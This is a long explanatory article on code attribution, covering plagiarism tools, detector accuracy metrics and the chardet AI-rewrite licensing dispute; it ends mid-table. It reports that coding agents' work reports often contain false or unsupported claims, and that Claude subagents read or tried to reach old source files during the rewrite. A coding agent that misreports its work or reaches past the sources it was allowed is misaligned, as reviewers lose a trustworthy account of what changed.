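# Attributing AI-generated code: what plagiarism and authorship detection can show, and how to check the work of AI agents

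## What is being claimed when code is handed in

Code attribution means finding out where a piece of code came from and who, or what, wrote it. Programming teachers do it when two homework solutions look alike, and security investigators do it with the remains of a computer virus. It now has a further use because large language models ("models" for short) write much of the new code. These are programs trained on large amounts of text and code that produce new text or code from a prompt.

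A coding agent is a model that works on programming tasks in many steps, using tools to read and edit files and run commands. On the code-sharing site GitHub, agents commonly hand in their work as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code repository, with a title and description. The repository's maintainers accept or refuse it. The agent also writes a work report, its own account of what it did and achieved. The session log records the agent's messages, commands, file reads and results step by step, but the person judging the work may not receive it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report often becomes the main account of what changed, because developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions and another agent that resumes the work later depends on records of what went before.

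Suppose an agent opens a pull request that fixes a crash. The agent describes the fix as new code and reports that all the tests passed. A reviewer who approves the change accepts several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### Where the methods came from

The methods for checking such claims are much older than the agents. *Source-code Similarity Detection and Detection Tools Used in Academia* (Novak, Joy and Kermek, 2019) traces the search for copied code in programming courses to the 1970s. A 1976 paper by Ottenstein compared programs by their counts of operators (symbols such as the plus sign) and operands (the values and names they act on), and nearly equal counts were a reason to look closer. Teachers needed software because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the class size. A class of 50 has 1,225 pairs, according to *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection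 in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025). *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024) names MOSS and JPlag as the most popular free tools. Tools of this kind give each pair a similarity score, which is the share of the two programs that the tool can match to each other.

A separate line of work grew out of the study of literary style, where scholars have used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, in disputes such as who wrote Shakespeare's plays. In *Software Forensics*, Spafford and Weeber (1992) asked whether an investigator could identify an intruder from a fragment of code left behind in a break-in. Gray, Sallis and MacDonell (1997), in a paper also titled *Software Forensics*, divided the field into separate tasks: determining whether two pieces of code have the same author, identifying the author of a piece of code, inferring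 the author's background, and judging whether the author meant to do harm.

Authorship is harder to establish for programs than for plays. *Authorship Analysis* (Krsul and Spafford, 1996) gives three reasons: programmers reuse code, they work in teams, and automatic formatting tools erase their layout habits. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a repository where agents and people edit the same files.

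### Five separate questions

People who ask whether code is "really" someone's work usually mean one or more of these:

- Did the code come from a known source?
- Did the named author write it?
- Did a person or a machine write it?
- Which model or agent wrote it?
- Did the work happen in the way the report describes?

A match with a known source is evidence of reuse. Under the definition the Dolos paper adopts, reuse is plagiarism only if the person also fails to acknowledge adequately that the code is someone else's. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. Their search tool finds candidate sources for a fragment, but whether the reuse is plagiarism may also depend on attribution, licences and context, which similarity scores don't measure.

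An example from Krsul and Spafford shows how detecting copied code differs from identifying its author. A student copies a program, writes new comments, renames the variables, moves the brackets, reorders the functions and changes one type of loop into another. A tool that looks for copies should still match the two programs, but one that analyzes style should report different authors because the student's changes reflect her own habits. Conversely, copy detection cannot tell whether one person wrote two entirely different programs.

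Code stylometry, the identification of authors by measurable habits in their code such as naming, layout and structure, is the usual way to check whether the named author wrote the code. Authorship attribution chooses the author from a list of candidates, while authorship verification decides whether two programs have the same author. Attribution from a closed list, which assumes the true author is on it, will pick somebody even when that assumption is false. A teacher or reviewer typically doubts that one named person wrote the code, which is a verification problem. However, *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found a strong focus on attribution from closed lists, with verification less explored.

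An AI-code detector judges whether a human or a model wrote a piece of code, but some code is written by both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a single pull request may contain a person's outline, a model's implementation and tests, and a person's later repairs. In *AICD Bench*, a large test collection for detectors, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) therefore include a task with four classes: human code, machine code, a hybrid of both, and machine code made to look human. In a separate task, they ask only for the model's family (11 families covering 77 models), because they consider naming individual models impractical as their number grows. Even a correct model name would not identify the agent, because different agents can run on the same model.

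None of this covers how the code was produced. Code can be original, be written by the agent named on the pull request, and still come with a report of tests that never ran. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines a similar weakness in pull request descriptions that agents generate without human oversight, which may disagree with the code change they accompany.

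### The student's case and the agent's case

Most detection tools grew up around the student, and their habits of thought carry over badly to the agent.

| | A student's homework | An agent's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | The student, by submitting the work under their own name | The agent, in its report and description, and sometimes a developer who submits the work from a personal account |
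| What is in dispute | Whether the student wrote the program, copied it or had a model write it | Where the code came from, which model or agent wrote it, and whether the reported steps took place |
| What evidence is at hand | The program, the rest of the class's submissions, perhaps the student's earlier work | The code change, account names and commit records, and the session log if someone kept it |

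A student can be accused solely of submitting code that a model wrote. Sağlam and Schmid note that whether this counts as plagiarism is still debated, but a course that forbids models needs to know whether one wrote the code even if it isn't plagiarism. A mistake mainly harms one person, and Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, consider a false accusation significantly worse than a missed case.

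Pull requests from AI agents are usually labelled as machine-written. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 of them, largely by searching for these labels. A later version of the collection holds 932,791, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Cognition's Devin has an account name that ends in "[bot]", GitHub's Copilot works on branches (separate lines of changes) whose names begin with "copilot/", and Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line that credits Claude as co-author. Running a detector on such pull requests would, at best, repeat the information in the label.

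Visible use of agents has also become common in some parts of GitHub. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces such as agent configuration files and agent names on commits (saved sets of changes). They found these traces in about 72% of 12,794 recent projects, compared with 26% of older ones. The sample excludes very small and little-noticed projects, and *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) still describes most GitHub repositories as showing no trace of agents.

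Repository records don't always show when an agent wrote the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts, while Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. If that developer removes the line crediting the agent, the work looks like a person's. In Robbes and colleagues' sample, more than a quarter of the new projects with agent files had no commit that the researchers could link to an agent. Some may have made little use of the agent, and others may have hidden it. Projects that ban or restrict AI code therefore still have reason to ask whether a machine wrote a contribution.

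For most other reviewers, trying to recognise generated code is a poor use of effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that machine-written code has no stable visual signature, and that a project does better to record the origin of code where reviewers will see it. The book's main evidence is a 2024 laboratory study of 28 developers. They could not reliably recognise generated code unaided, but when told which code was generated, they searched and verified more and their repairs improved. The code fragments were short, so the size of the effect in a real repository is uncertain.

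A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote the code still has harder questions to settle. Gurioli and colleagues warn that models may reproduce code from their training data word for word without naming its author, so knowing that an agent wrote the code does not settle where it came from. Anyone can add or delete a credit line, so it cannot establish which agent wrote the code. The report is the agent's own account of its work, so it is not independent evidence of what the agent did.

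### Measuring a detector on 100 programs

Several of the later checks return a score or a verdict, and published accuracy figures mean little unless the reader knows which measure they use. For example, suppose two hypothetical detectors each classify the same 100 programs, half written by models and half by people. Detector A mislabels some programs of each kind, while Detector B labels every program "AI".

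| Who wrote the program | Number of programs | Labelled "AI" by detector A | Labelled "AI" by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| A person | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Detector A is right about 40 of the model's programs and 45 of the human ones, so its accuracy is 85%. Detector B, which doesn't examine the code, is right about 50 programs and wrong about 50, so its accuracy is 50%. Any detector that ignores the code would score 50% on average on balanced data like this.

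Recall is the share of true cases that a test flags. For machine-written code, it is 80% for detector A and 100% for detector B. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test flags, which is 10% for A (5 of 50 human programs) and 100% for B. B reaches 100% recall by flagging every program, so recall should never be used alone. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 89% for A (40 of 45) and 50% for B (50 of 100). It depends on the base rate, meaning how common machine-written programs are among those examined.

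Detector B is more realistic than it looks. Burger and colleagues gave three general-purpose models 25 human-written texts on computing topics, all from before 2020, and asked who had written them. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 22 of the 25 as AI, a false positive rate of 88%. Claude 4 Sonnet wrongly flagged 28% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%. The sample was small and consisted mostly of explanations and other prose. The models easily recognised ordinary AI-generated text, so a test without human samples would have made all three look excellent.

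The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Detector A has an F1 of 0.84 for the class "AI" and 0.86 for the class "human". The average of the two, 0.85, is its macro-F1. Detector B has an F1 of 0.67 for "AI" and zero for "human", because it never labels a program human, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. Macro-F1 is useful when the classes are uneven. If 90 of the 100 programs came from models, detector B's accuracy would rise to 90%, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47. Orel and colleagues chose macro-F1 so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

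*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 of 97% for a classifier trained to tell five coding agents apart. Nearly two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly. Only 1.4% came from Claude Code. When the classifier attributed a pull request to Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time (precision), but it identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests (recall). Averaging the F1 scores with equal weight for each agent gives about 89%.

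Many detectors return a score, and the user must decide how high a score is suspicious. AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector without setting such a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 programs form 2,500 pairs of one machine program and one human program. Detector B gives both programs in every pair the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Measuring without a threshold is useful because, as Sağlam and Schmid argue about tests of plagiarism tools, no single threshold fits all collections of programs, and researchers who choose one after seeing the results can favour a tool. A teacher or reviewer who uses a detector still has to choose a threshold.

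These figures apply only to the 100 programs in the table and others like them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. If detector A was trained on short Python exercises, its 10% false positive rate doesn't predict how it will perform on a web server in Go, or on code from a model released last month. Orel and colleagues measure the effect of this shift by training detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then testing them on new languages, on new kinds of software such as research code, and finally on both changes together.

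## Checking code against a known source

A reviewer who suspects that an agent copied its crash fix from an existing project can compare the two pieces of code. Comparing them as plain text works badly because renaming one variable changes every line that uses it. MOSS, JPlag and the newer Dolos therefore reduce each program to its structure and look for long stretches that both programs share.

### Turning code into tokens

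The first Python function below averages the positive numbers in a list. The second is a copy with new names and two added `print` lines.

```python
def mean_positive(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total = total + v
            count = count + 1
    return total / count

def average(numbers):
    s = 0
    n = 0
    print("start")
    for x in numbers:
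        if x > 0:
            s = s + x
            print(s)
            n = n + 1
    return s / n
```

JPlag replaces code like this with tokens, each of which stands for a structural element such as an assignment or the start of a loop. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, published in 2002, explain that a copier can easily change the surface of a program but not its structure. JPlag therefore ignores spacing, comments and names, and by default it also ignores the contents of expressions. They describe the tokens for Java. A simplified set for Python gives these two streams:

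```
Original (11 tokens):
DEF ASSIGN ASSIGN FOR IF ASSIGN ASSIGN END_IF END_FOR RETURN END_DEF

Copy (13 tokens):
DEF ASSIGN ASSIGN CALL FOR IF ASSIGN CALL ASSIGN END_IF END_FOR RETURN END_DEF
```

The new names don't change the token stream, so a copy that differed only in its names would have exactly the same stream as the original. But each `print` line adds a CALL token, and together these tokens split the shared sequence into runs of three, three and five tokens.

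### How MOSS compares programs

MOSS, short for Measure Of Software Similarity, has run as an internet service since 1997. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, described its method in 2003. MOSS has to search large collections, so it keeps only a small sample of each program, known as its fingerprints. It works in four steps:

1. It normalises the code, for instance by replacing every variable name with the same symbol.
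2. It takes every run of *k* consecutive tokens and computes a hash of it. A hash is a number that is always the same for identical runs and almost always different for different ones.
3. It slides a window across the hashes, *w* at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. This is the step called winnowing.
4. It looks up the kept hashes in an index of all the programs and ranks the pairs of programs by how many they share.

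The table applies steps 2 and 3 to the two Python functions, with *k* = 3, *w* = 2 and invented hash values.

| | Hashes of the three-token runs, in order | Fingerprints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 17, 71, 38, 64, 29, 45, 12, 80 | 17, 38, 29, 12 |
| Copy | 52, 33, 90, 26, 38, 75, 59, 21, 45, 12, 80 | 33, 26, 38, 59, 21, 12 |

If the copy differed from the original only in its names, it would have all four of the original's fingerprints. Because it also has added lines, it has only two of them, 38 and 12.

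Winnowing guarantees that if two programs share a run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 tokens, they share at least one fingerprint from it. A run of that length contains *w* overlapping runs of *k* tokens, whose hashes fill one window. That window holds the same hashes in both programs, so MOSS keeps the same smallest hash in both. In the example, the guarantee applies to runs of four or more tokens, so it covers the five-token run at the end of the functions, which supplies fingerprint 12. MOSS can miss shorter runs. It finds "FOR IF ASSIGN", whose hash of 38 is the smallest in at least one window of each program, but misses "DEF ASSIGN ASSIGN", whose hash of 52 is never the smallest.

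Simpler ways of sampling have no such guarantee. If a tool kept every tenth hash, one extra token at the top of a file would shift all the positions and could hide a complete copy. Keeping only hashes divisible by 50 avoids this problem but can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint. Winnowing with a window of 100 kept about the same number of hashes, roughly 2%, without such gaps.

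The value of *k* sets how long a match must be to count. Two programmers who have never met will both write a loop that adds up a list, so very short matches are not evidence of copying. Schleimer and colleagues reported from informal trials that each type of document has a value of *k* at which most matches come from copying, while a slightly smaller value brings in many obvious false matches.

### How JPlag compares programs

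JPlag compares the complete token streams of each pair. Its method, greedy string tiling, goes back to Wise, in *YAP3*, who developed it after noticing that students shuffle independent pieces of code. JPlag searches for the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs and marks those tokens as used. It then looks for the longest run among the remaining tokens, and continues until no shared run reaches a minimum length, which is nine tokens by default in the 2002 version. A run counts wherever it stands in the file, so moving a long function to another place hardly affects the result. The similarity score is:

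similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)

The Python functions are too short for a minimum match length of nine tokens, so suppose the minimum is four. A copy that changes only the names scores 2 × 11 / (11 + 11), or 100%. With the `print` lines added, only the five-token run is long enough to count, and the score falls to 2 × 5 / (11 + 13), or 42%, even though the copy still has all 11 of the original's tokens in order. Adding one more line before `return` would leave no run of four tokens, so the score would be zero.

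Lowering the minimum to three would raise the score with two `print` lines to 92%. However, it would also raise the scores of unrelated programs, for the same reason that MOSS cannot use a very small *k*.

Dolos combines the two approaches by parsing programs into tokens, as JPlag does, and selecting fingerprints by winnowing. Sağlam and Schmid left it out of their main tests because it could not handle programs with several files. In a smaller trial, they ran all three tools on copies of student programs with automatically inserted statements. Each tool gave the copies similarity scores low enough to overlap with those of unrelated programs.

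### What the score can establish

The method performs well on ordinary student work. Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on four sets of Java programs, flagging every pair with a score above 50%. In three sets, with average lengths of 118 to 263 lines, it found every copied pair and flagged no others. The fourth task, multiplying permutations, took only 43 lines. JPlag found four of the six suspected pairs in that set and also flagged seven innocent ones. Prechelt and colleagues were not certain that the six pairs were copies, because independent solutions to such a small task look much alike. Many fixes by coding agents are shorter than 43 lines, so a high score on one of them is weak evidence of copying.

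A high similarity score between two longer programs means they probably share a source, though the reason may be innocent. In the set with the longest programs, Prechelt and colleagues found two pairs that were very similar but that they did not consider plagiarism. One pair of students had apparently worked together at the start and finished separately, and the other pair had built on code from an earlier exercise. MOSS can discard matches with code that the teacher handed out, and JPlag has a similar option for a framework common to all submissions. Someone reviewing an agent's pull request would likewise want to exclude project templates and generated files before interpreting the score.

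JPlag's score also cannot show who copied from whom, or whether both took the code from a third source, because the formula gives the same number whichever program comes first. Dates, commit histories and earlier drafts can help answer those questions.

The formula can give a low score even when a whole file has been copied, if the other file is much larger. Suppose an agent's 1,900-token file includes all of a 100-token source file. The formula gives 2 × 100 / 2,000, or 10%. For programs of very different sizes, JPlag's help page *Match ranking* describes an alternative, which is to calculate the share of each program that the match covers and rank pairs by the larger share. Here that is 100%, because the match covers the whole source file. This ranking is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether a large contribution contains somebody else's small library.

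None of these measures can find a source that is missing from the comparison set. A teacher normally compares the members of one class's submissions with each other, and perhaps with submissions from earlier years. The possible sources of an agent's code include every public repository, so the reviewer needs a suspected source before using such a tool. If a model writes a fresh solution from the assignment text, there may be no original to match. At most, submissions from students who used the same model may resemble one another. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 solutions to each of three assignments, and the median similarity between two of its solutions was 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for two human-written solutions.

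### What happens when someone alters the copy

JPlag's early success depended partly on how much work it takes to disguise a program. Prechelt and colleagues invited volunteers to download programs and disguise them the way a cheating student might. Most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on it. At the 50% threshold, JPlag caught 92% of the copied pairs for the longer program and 73% for the 43-line one. Nearly every volunteer wasted effort on changes that don't affect the tokens, such as new names or a new layout. Structural changes usually kept JPlag from matching the code where they occurred, but few volunteers made enough of them across a whole program to escape detection.

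*Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (Cheers, Lin and Smith, 2021) tested 11 tools on simulated student plagiarism with increasing amounts of alteration. JPlag and a similar tool, Plaggie, were the most robust, but no tool withstood small structural changes spread through the whole program, which software can make automatically.

Sağlam and Schmid measured how altering code affects JPlag scores, using six sets of real student programs in Java and C++. They altered copies of honest solutions in three ways. One tool inserted statements that do nothing, and another applied refactorings, which change the structure of code but preserve its behaviour. They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite five programs from each set, using 15 different prompts. The table gives the median JPlag score between an altered copy and its source, next to the median for two unrelated solutions.

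| Assignment (average length) | Unrelated solutions | Inserted statements | Refactoring | GPT-4 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search, Java (131 lines) | 5% | 11% | 19% | 55% |
| Spanning tree, Java (85 lines) | 0% | 20% | 18% | 67% |
| Tic-tac-toe, Java (236 lines) | 6% | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| Board game, Java (1,529 lines) | 16% | 19% | 35% | not tested |
| First C++ homework (282 lines) | 10% | 19% | not tested | 20% |
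| Second C++ homework (123 lines) | 12% | 19% | not tested | 41% |

In the tic-tac-toe assignment, a copy with inserted statements resembled its source slightly less than two independently written solutions resembled each other. The 50% threshold that worked in 2002 would miss the typical altered copy in every column except GPT-4's, where it would catch the typical copy for only two of the five assignments.

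GPT-4 lowered similarity scores less than the simpler programs did, and its results varied widely. In the graph search set, a quarter of the rewritten copies scored 28% or less and another quarter scored 81% or more. The rewrites were not guaranteed to behave like the originals, so some of the low scores may belong to programs that a teacher would have marked as wrong. In more than 50 attempts, GPT-4 failed to produce a valid rewrite of three programs longer than 300 lines. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these limits are weak evidence about current agents, which can rewrite whole repositories, as in the disputed case of the Python library chardet.

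### Defences that look past the changes

Sağlam and Schmid also tested two additions to JPlag. The first, token sequence normalisation, runs before the comparison. It builds a graph of how statements depend on each other, removes those that affect nothing, and puts the rest into a standard order. It would keep the `print` lines in the Python example, since they change the program's output. It worked almost perfectly against the inserted statements in the Java sets, which had no effect, and raised the median score of the copies to between 97% and 100%. In the C++ sets the median rose only to about 40%. The method did not help against refactoring or GPT-4.

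The second addition, subsequence match merging, matches tokens more tolerantly. After the comparison, it joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap, including matches too short to count alone. In the Python example, it would join the three runs separated by the `print` lines, and counting their 11 tokens as matched would bring the score back to 92%. Because the method does not depend on how the copier altered the code, it helped to some degree against every kind of change. For refactored copies of the tic-tac-toe program, the median rose from 14% to 25%. The drawback is that unrelated programs also look more alike, by about 1 to 7 percentage points at the median.

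Together, the two additions make disguised copying easier to notice. Sağlam and Schmid ran a program that keeps inserting statements into code until JPlag's similarity score drops to 25%. Against plain JPlag, this roughly doubled the size of the C++ homework programs. With both additions, the typical program had to grow to more than four times its original size, which a teacher would notice without any tool.

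Refactoring needs a different remedy because it replaces statements instead of adding them. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents Nocte, a system that converts each program into a code property graph, which records the program's syntax, the order in which its parts run and how they depend on one another. Nocte then applies 14 rules that rewrite equivalent structures into one standard form. For example, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaces a variable used only once with its value. Two versions that differ only in such choices then produce the same tokens for JPlag to compare.

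With Nocte, the median similarity of refactored copies was 76 to 92 percentage points higher than that of unrelated pairs on the four Java assignments. With plain JPlag, the gap was 8 to 19 points in Sağlam and Schmid's test on the same assignments. However, Nocte had an advantage because the program that altered the copies used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte's rules can undo. Maisch and colleagues acknowledge that refactorings outside these rules may still hide copying, and the rules are written for Java. Nocte brought no practically significant improvement against GPT-4's rewrites. A model isn't limited to a list of 14 changes, and it may alter the program's behaviour as well as its form.

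Another approach compares the instructions a compiler produces instead of the source code. Many differences in wording and layout disappear during compilation, and the method also works when a program is distributed without its source. A software birthmark is a set of features used to recognise copies of a program. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of distinct sequences of *k* consecutive instructions in a compiled Java file as its birthmark.

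They give the example of four instructions: `aload_0`, `getfield`, `ifnull`, `return`. With *k* = 2, the birthmark consists of three overlapping pairs. If a rewrite reverses the test, so that `ifnonnull` replaces `ifnull`, the two versions share only the first pair. The Dice index, one way to compare the sets, has the same form as JPlag's formula: twice the number of shared runs, divided by the total number in both sets. Here it is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33. With *k* = 3, the two versions would share nothing. With *k* = 1, they would score 0.75, but so would many unrelated programs, since most Java code uses the same common instructions.

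In a test published in July 2026, Fedorov and colleagues started with 19,277 Java files from public projects and kept the 352 that compiled separately and had a suitable length. They had three models (ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5) rewrite each file, with instructions to change its syntax, layout and structure but preserve what it does. They then compared each original with its rewrites and with unrelated files. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of rewrites it recognised and the share of unrelated files it cleared, which is high only when both shares are high.

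The Dice index averaged 0.946 on this measure for *k* from 2 to 6. Short runs of two or three instructions worked best. A measure that depends on the order of the runs averaged only 0.276, probably because the models rearranged so much of the code. Rewrites by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to recognise. With the weakest settings left out, the average was 0.86 for that model and about 0.93 for each of the other two. Fedorov and colleagues conclude that birthmarks remain effective when models rewrite the code.

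That is a better result than any JPlag variant achieved against GPT-4, but the test was also easier. The researchers picked the best threshold for every combination of settings after seeing the scores, so a reviewer should expect somewhat worse results. They also dropped the rewrites that did not compile, ranging from 10 for ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to 54 for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

The choice of unrelated files matters most. They came from different projects and mostly did different jobs, whereas the unrelated programs in the student tests all solved the same assignment. Comparing an agent's date parser with an existing one is closer to the student tests, since two independently written parsers will share many short runs of instructions because they do the same job. Fedorov and colleagues did not measure how often comparing birthmarks would wrongly flag such a pair as copied.

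## What a low similarity score shows after an AI rewrite

Teachers use similarity scores to find copies, and a low score normally means only that the tool gave them no reason to suspect copying. In March 2026, though, the maintainer of a popular Python library argued that a low score proved his AI-written version was independent of the code it replaced.

### The chardet rewrite

The library, chardet, guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by porting a Mozilla program to Python, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. The LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard regretting in 2021 that he could not change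 the licence.

On 2 March 2026, Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0. The project's *Changelog* (2026) calls it a ground-up rewrite under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse code on almost any terms. The package kept its name and public interface. Anthropic's model Claude had generated the code in five days from Blanchard's requirements and design.

Pilgrim objected two days later that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they knew the original code well and had not worked in a "clean room". In a clean-room reimplementation, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team writes new code from that specification without seeing the original source. The best-known example is Compaq's 1982 copy of the start-up software in IBM's personal computer (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

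Blanchard conceded that his project had no such separation. He replied that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could measure that independence directly. JPlag measured a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, while earlier releases mostly scored 80% to 93%.

### What Claude had read

In the same reply, Blanchard said that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree" and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. Willison soon pointed out that, according to the published plan for the rewrite, Claude had looked at one of the old files. In a later post, *Everything Claude Saw*, Blanchard went through the session transcripts and listed each time Claude had read the old source code or tried to access it.

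| Date (2026) | What happened | Who initiated it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) tried to list the old repository, and Blanchard refused permission | Claude |
| 25 February | Claude read a file that sorts encodings into eras | Blanchard |
| 25 February | Claude read two files used to prepare training data | Blanchard |
| 26 February | Claude read the interface file of two old versions to check function signatures | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard had requested |
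| 27 February | Subagents read the interface file and all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` | Claude |

The last of these was the largest, and came in a session about keeping old function options working. Blanchard had committed the complete detection engine two days earlier, so it cannot have influenced the engine's first version. He still calls it the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid, because the file contains design ideas from the Mozilla program, though he adds that 510 of its 567 lines are his own. He found no session in which Claude opened the files that did the core detection.

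His first account was accurate about the empty repository but not about the whole process, because the subagents could fetch old files from GitHub. Nobody could have learned this from the JPlag score, which was about 1.3% both before and after the disclosure. The correction came entirely from the plan and the transcripts.

Claude also knew chardet from its training data. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old version without looking anything up, it reproduced much of the architecture, but left out several components and invented names for constants that have none in the code. An instruction not to read the old files does not remove that knowledge.

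### Average and maximum scores

Blanchard's later post gives two JPlag figures for each pair of versions. Three of the pairs are enough to show how differently the figures can behave:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

JPlag's usual score is the average similarity, which is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both programs. The maximum similarity is based on the share of each program's tokens that match the other program, and it is the larger of those two shares. Suppose version 5.2.0 had 1,000 tokens and 800 of them reappeared in version 6.0.0, which had 47,500 tokens. The maximum would be 800 / 1,000, or 80%, but the average would be 2 × 800 / 48,500, or 3.3%.

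Something like this happened in version 6.0.0. Blanchard explains that he kept the detection code unchanged but added a lot of training infrastructure around it. Someone could have passed 6.0.0 off as a rewrite by quoting only the average similarity score.

For version 7.0.0 he cited the maximum, the stricter figure. The 1.30% comes from three matches totaling 47 tokens. One is a block of import statements, another sets up a command-line tool, and the third pairs a list of language codes with unrelated variable assignments.

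Blanchard's other evidence includes `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line of a file. It attributes all 3,931 lines of version 7.0.0 to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim. But Claude generated those lines, so the command shows who committed the code rather than who wrote it.

### The argument over independence

Blanchard also points to the change in design. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running confidence score. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages in sequence, each of which either determines the answer or narrows the list of candidates. He notes that detectors written separately for Firefox and by Google use similar techniques, which suggests that programmers arrive at them because of the nature of the problem.

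Blanchard's legal argument relies on *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US case from 1992. Under its test, a court first sets aside whatever the task or outside constraints require, then compares what is left. He believes that nothing protectable is left.

Some specialists in open-source licensing tend to agree with him. In a discussion that Beasley (2026) started on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, Richard Fontana of Red Hat wrote that he was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work. Fontana co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana's view is probably right under copyright law, though she says keeping the old name may have been a mistake.

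The objectors think the process matters more than the score. The essay *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* argues that a clean room gets its legal force from the wall between the two teams, and that a model trained on the old source is on the wrong side of that wall. Meeker takes nearly the opposite view, that an AI can be a neutral party between the specification's writer and the new code. The essay also objects that 1.3% similarity does not settle whether the new code contains protected expression from the old.

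Corbet reports a simpler objection, which is that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would be low, yet most people would agree that the result was derived from the original. A comparison tool would fail to flag this plainly derived code, which counts against the score whatever the courts decide about chardet.

No court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind. Bradley Kuhn wrote that he is leading an analysis of the case at the Software Freedom Conservancy and that it will take a long time. He advised commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime. On 24 March, according to its changelog, chardet moved from the MIT licence to 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution. Blanchard made the change to avoid the separate question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code.

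### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

The chardet figure came from a single rewrite, so it could not show what scores such rewrites usually get. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave agents the complete original and asked them to rewrite it in the same language, which is the situation least favourable to a claim of independence. If rewrites made with full access still score low, a low score cannot rule out that the agent had access to the original.

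The researchers chose six popular copyleft Python projects and ran each agent through GitHub Copilot. An operator pasted in a fixed prompt, typed "Continue" whenever the agent stopped early, and never edited the code. The agent then had to fix its rewrite until it passed five or six test cases comparing the rewrite's output with the original's. None of the prompts asked the agent to hide a copy or get around a licence.

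For the first 15 rewrites, five agents each rewrote the same face-swapping program under three different prompts. All 15 rewrites eventually passed the tests, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. When agents were told to use new names but keep the file layout, the median JPlag similarity to the original was 64%. It was 51% when they were also told to use a different programming style, and 22% when they were told to create a new architecture from scratch.

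For the other 54 rewrites, three agents (running Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus) each rewrote all six projects three times with the ground-up prompt. This gave nine rewrites per project:

| Project | Median similarity | Lowest | Highest | Rewrites below 25% | Agents with runs on both sides of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
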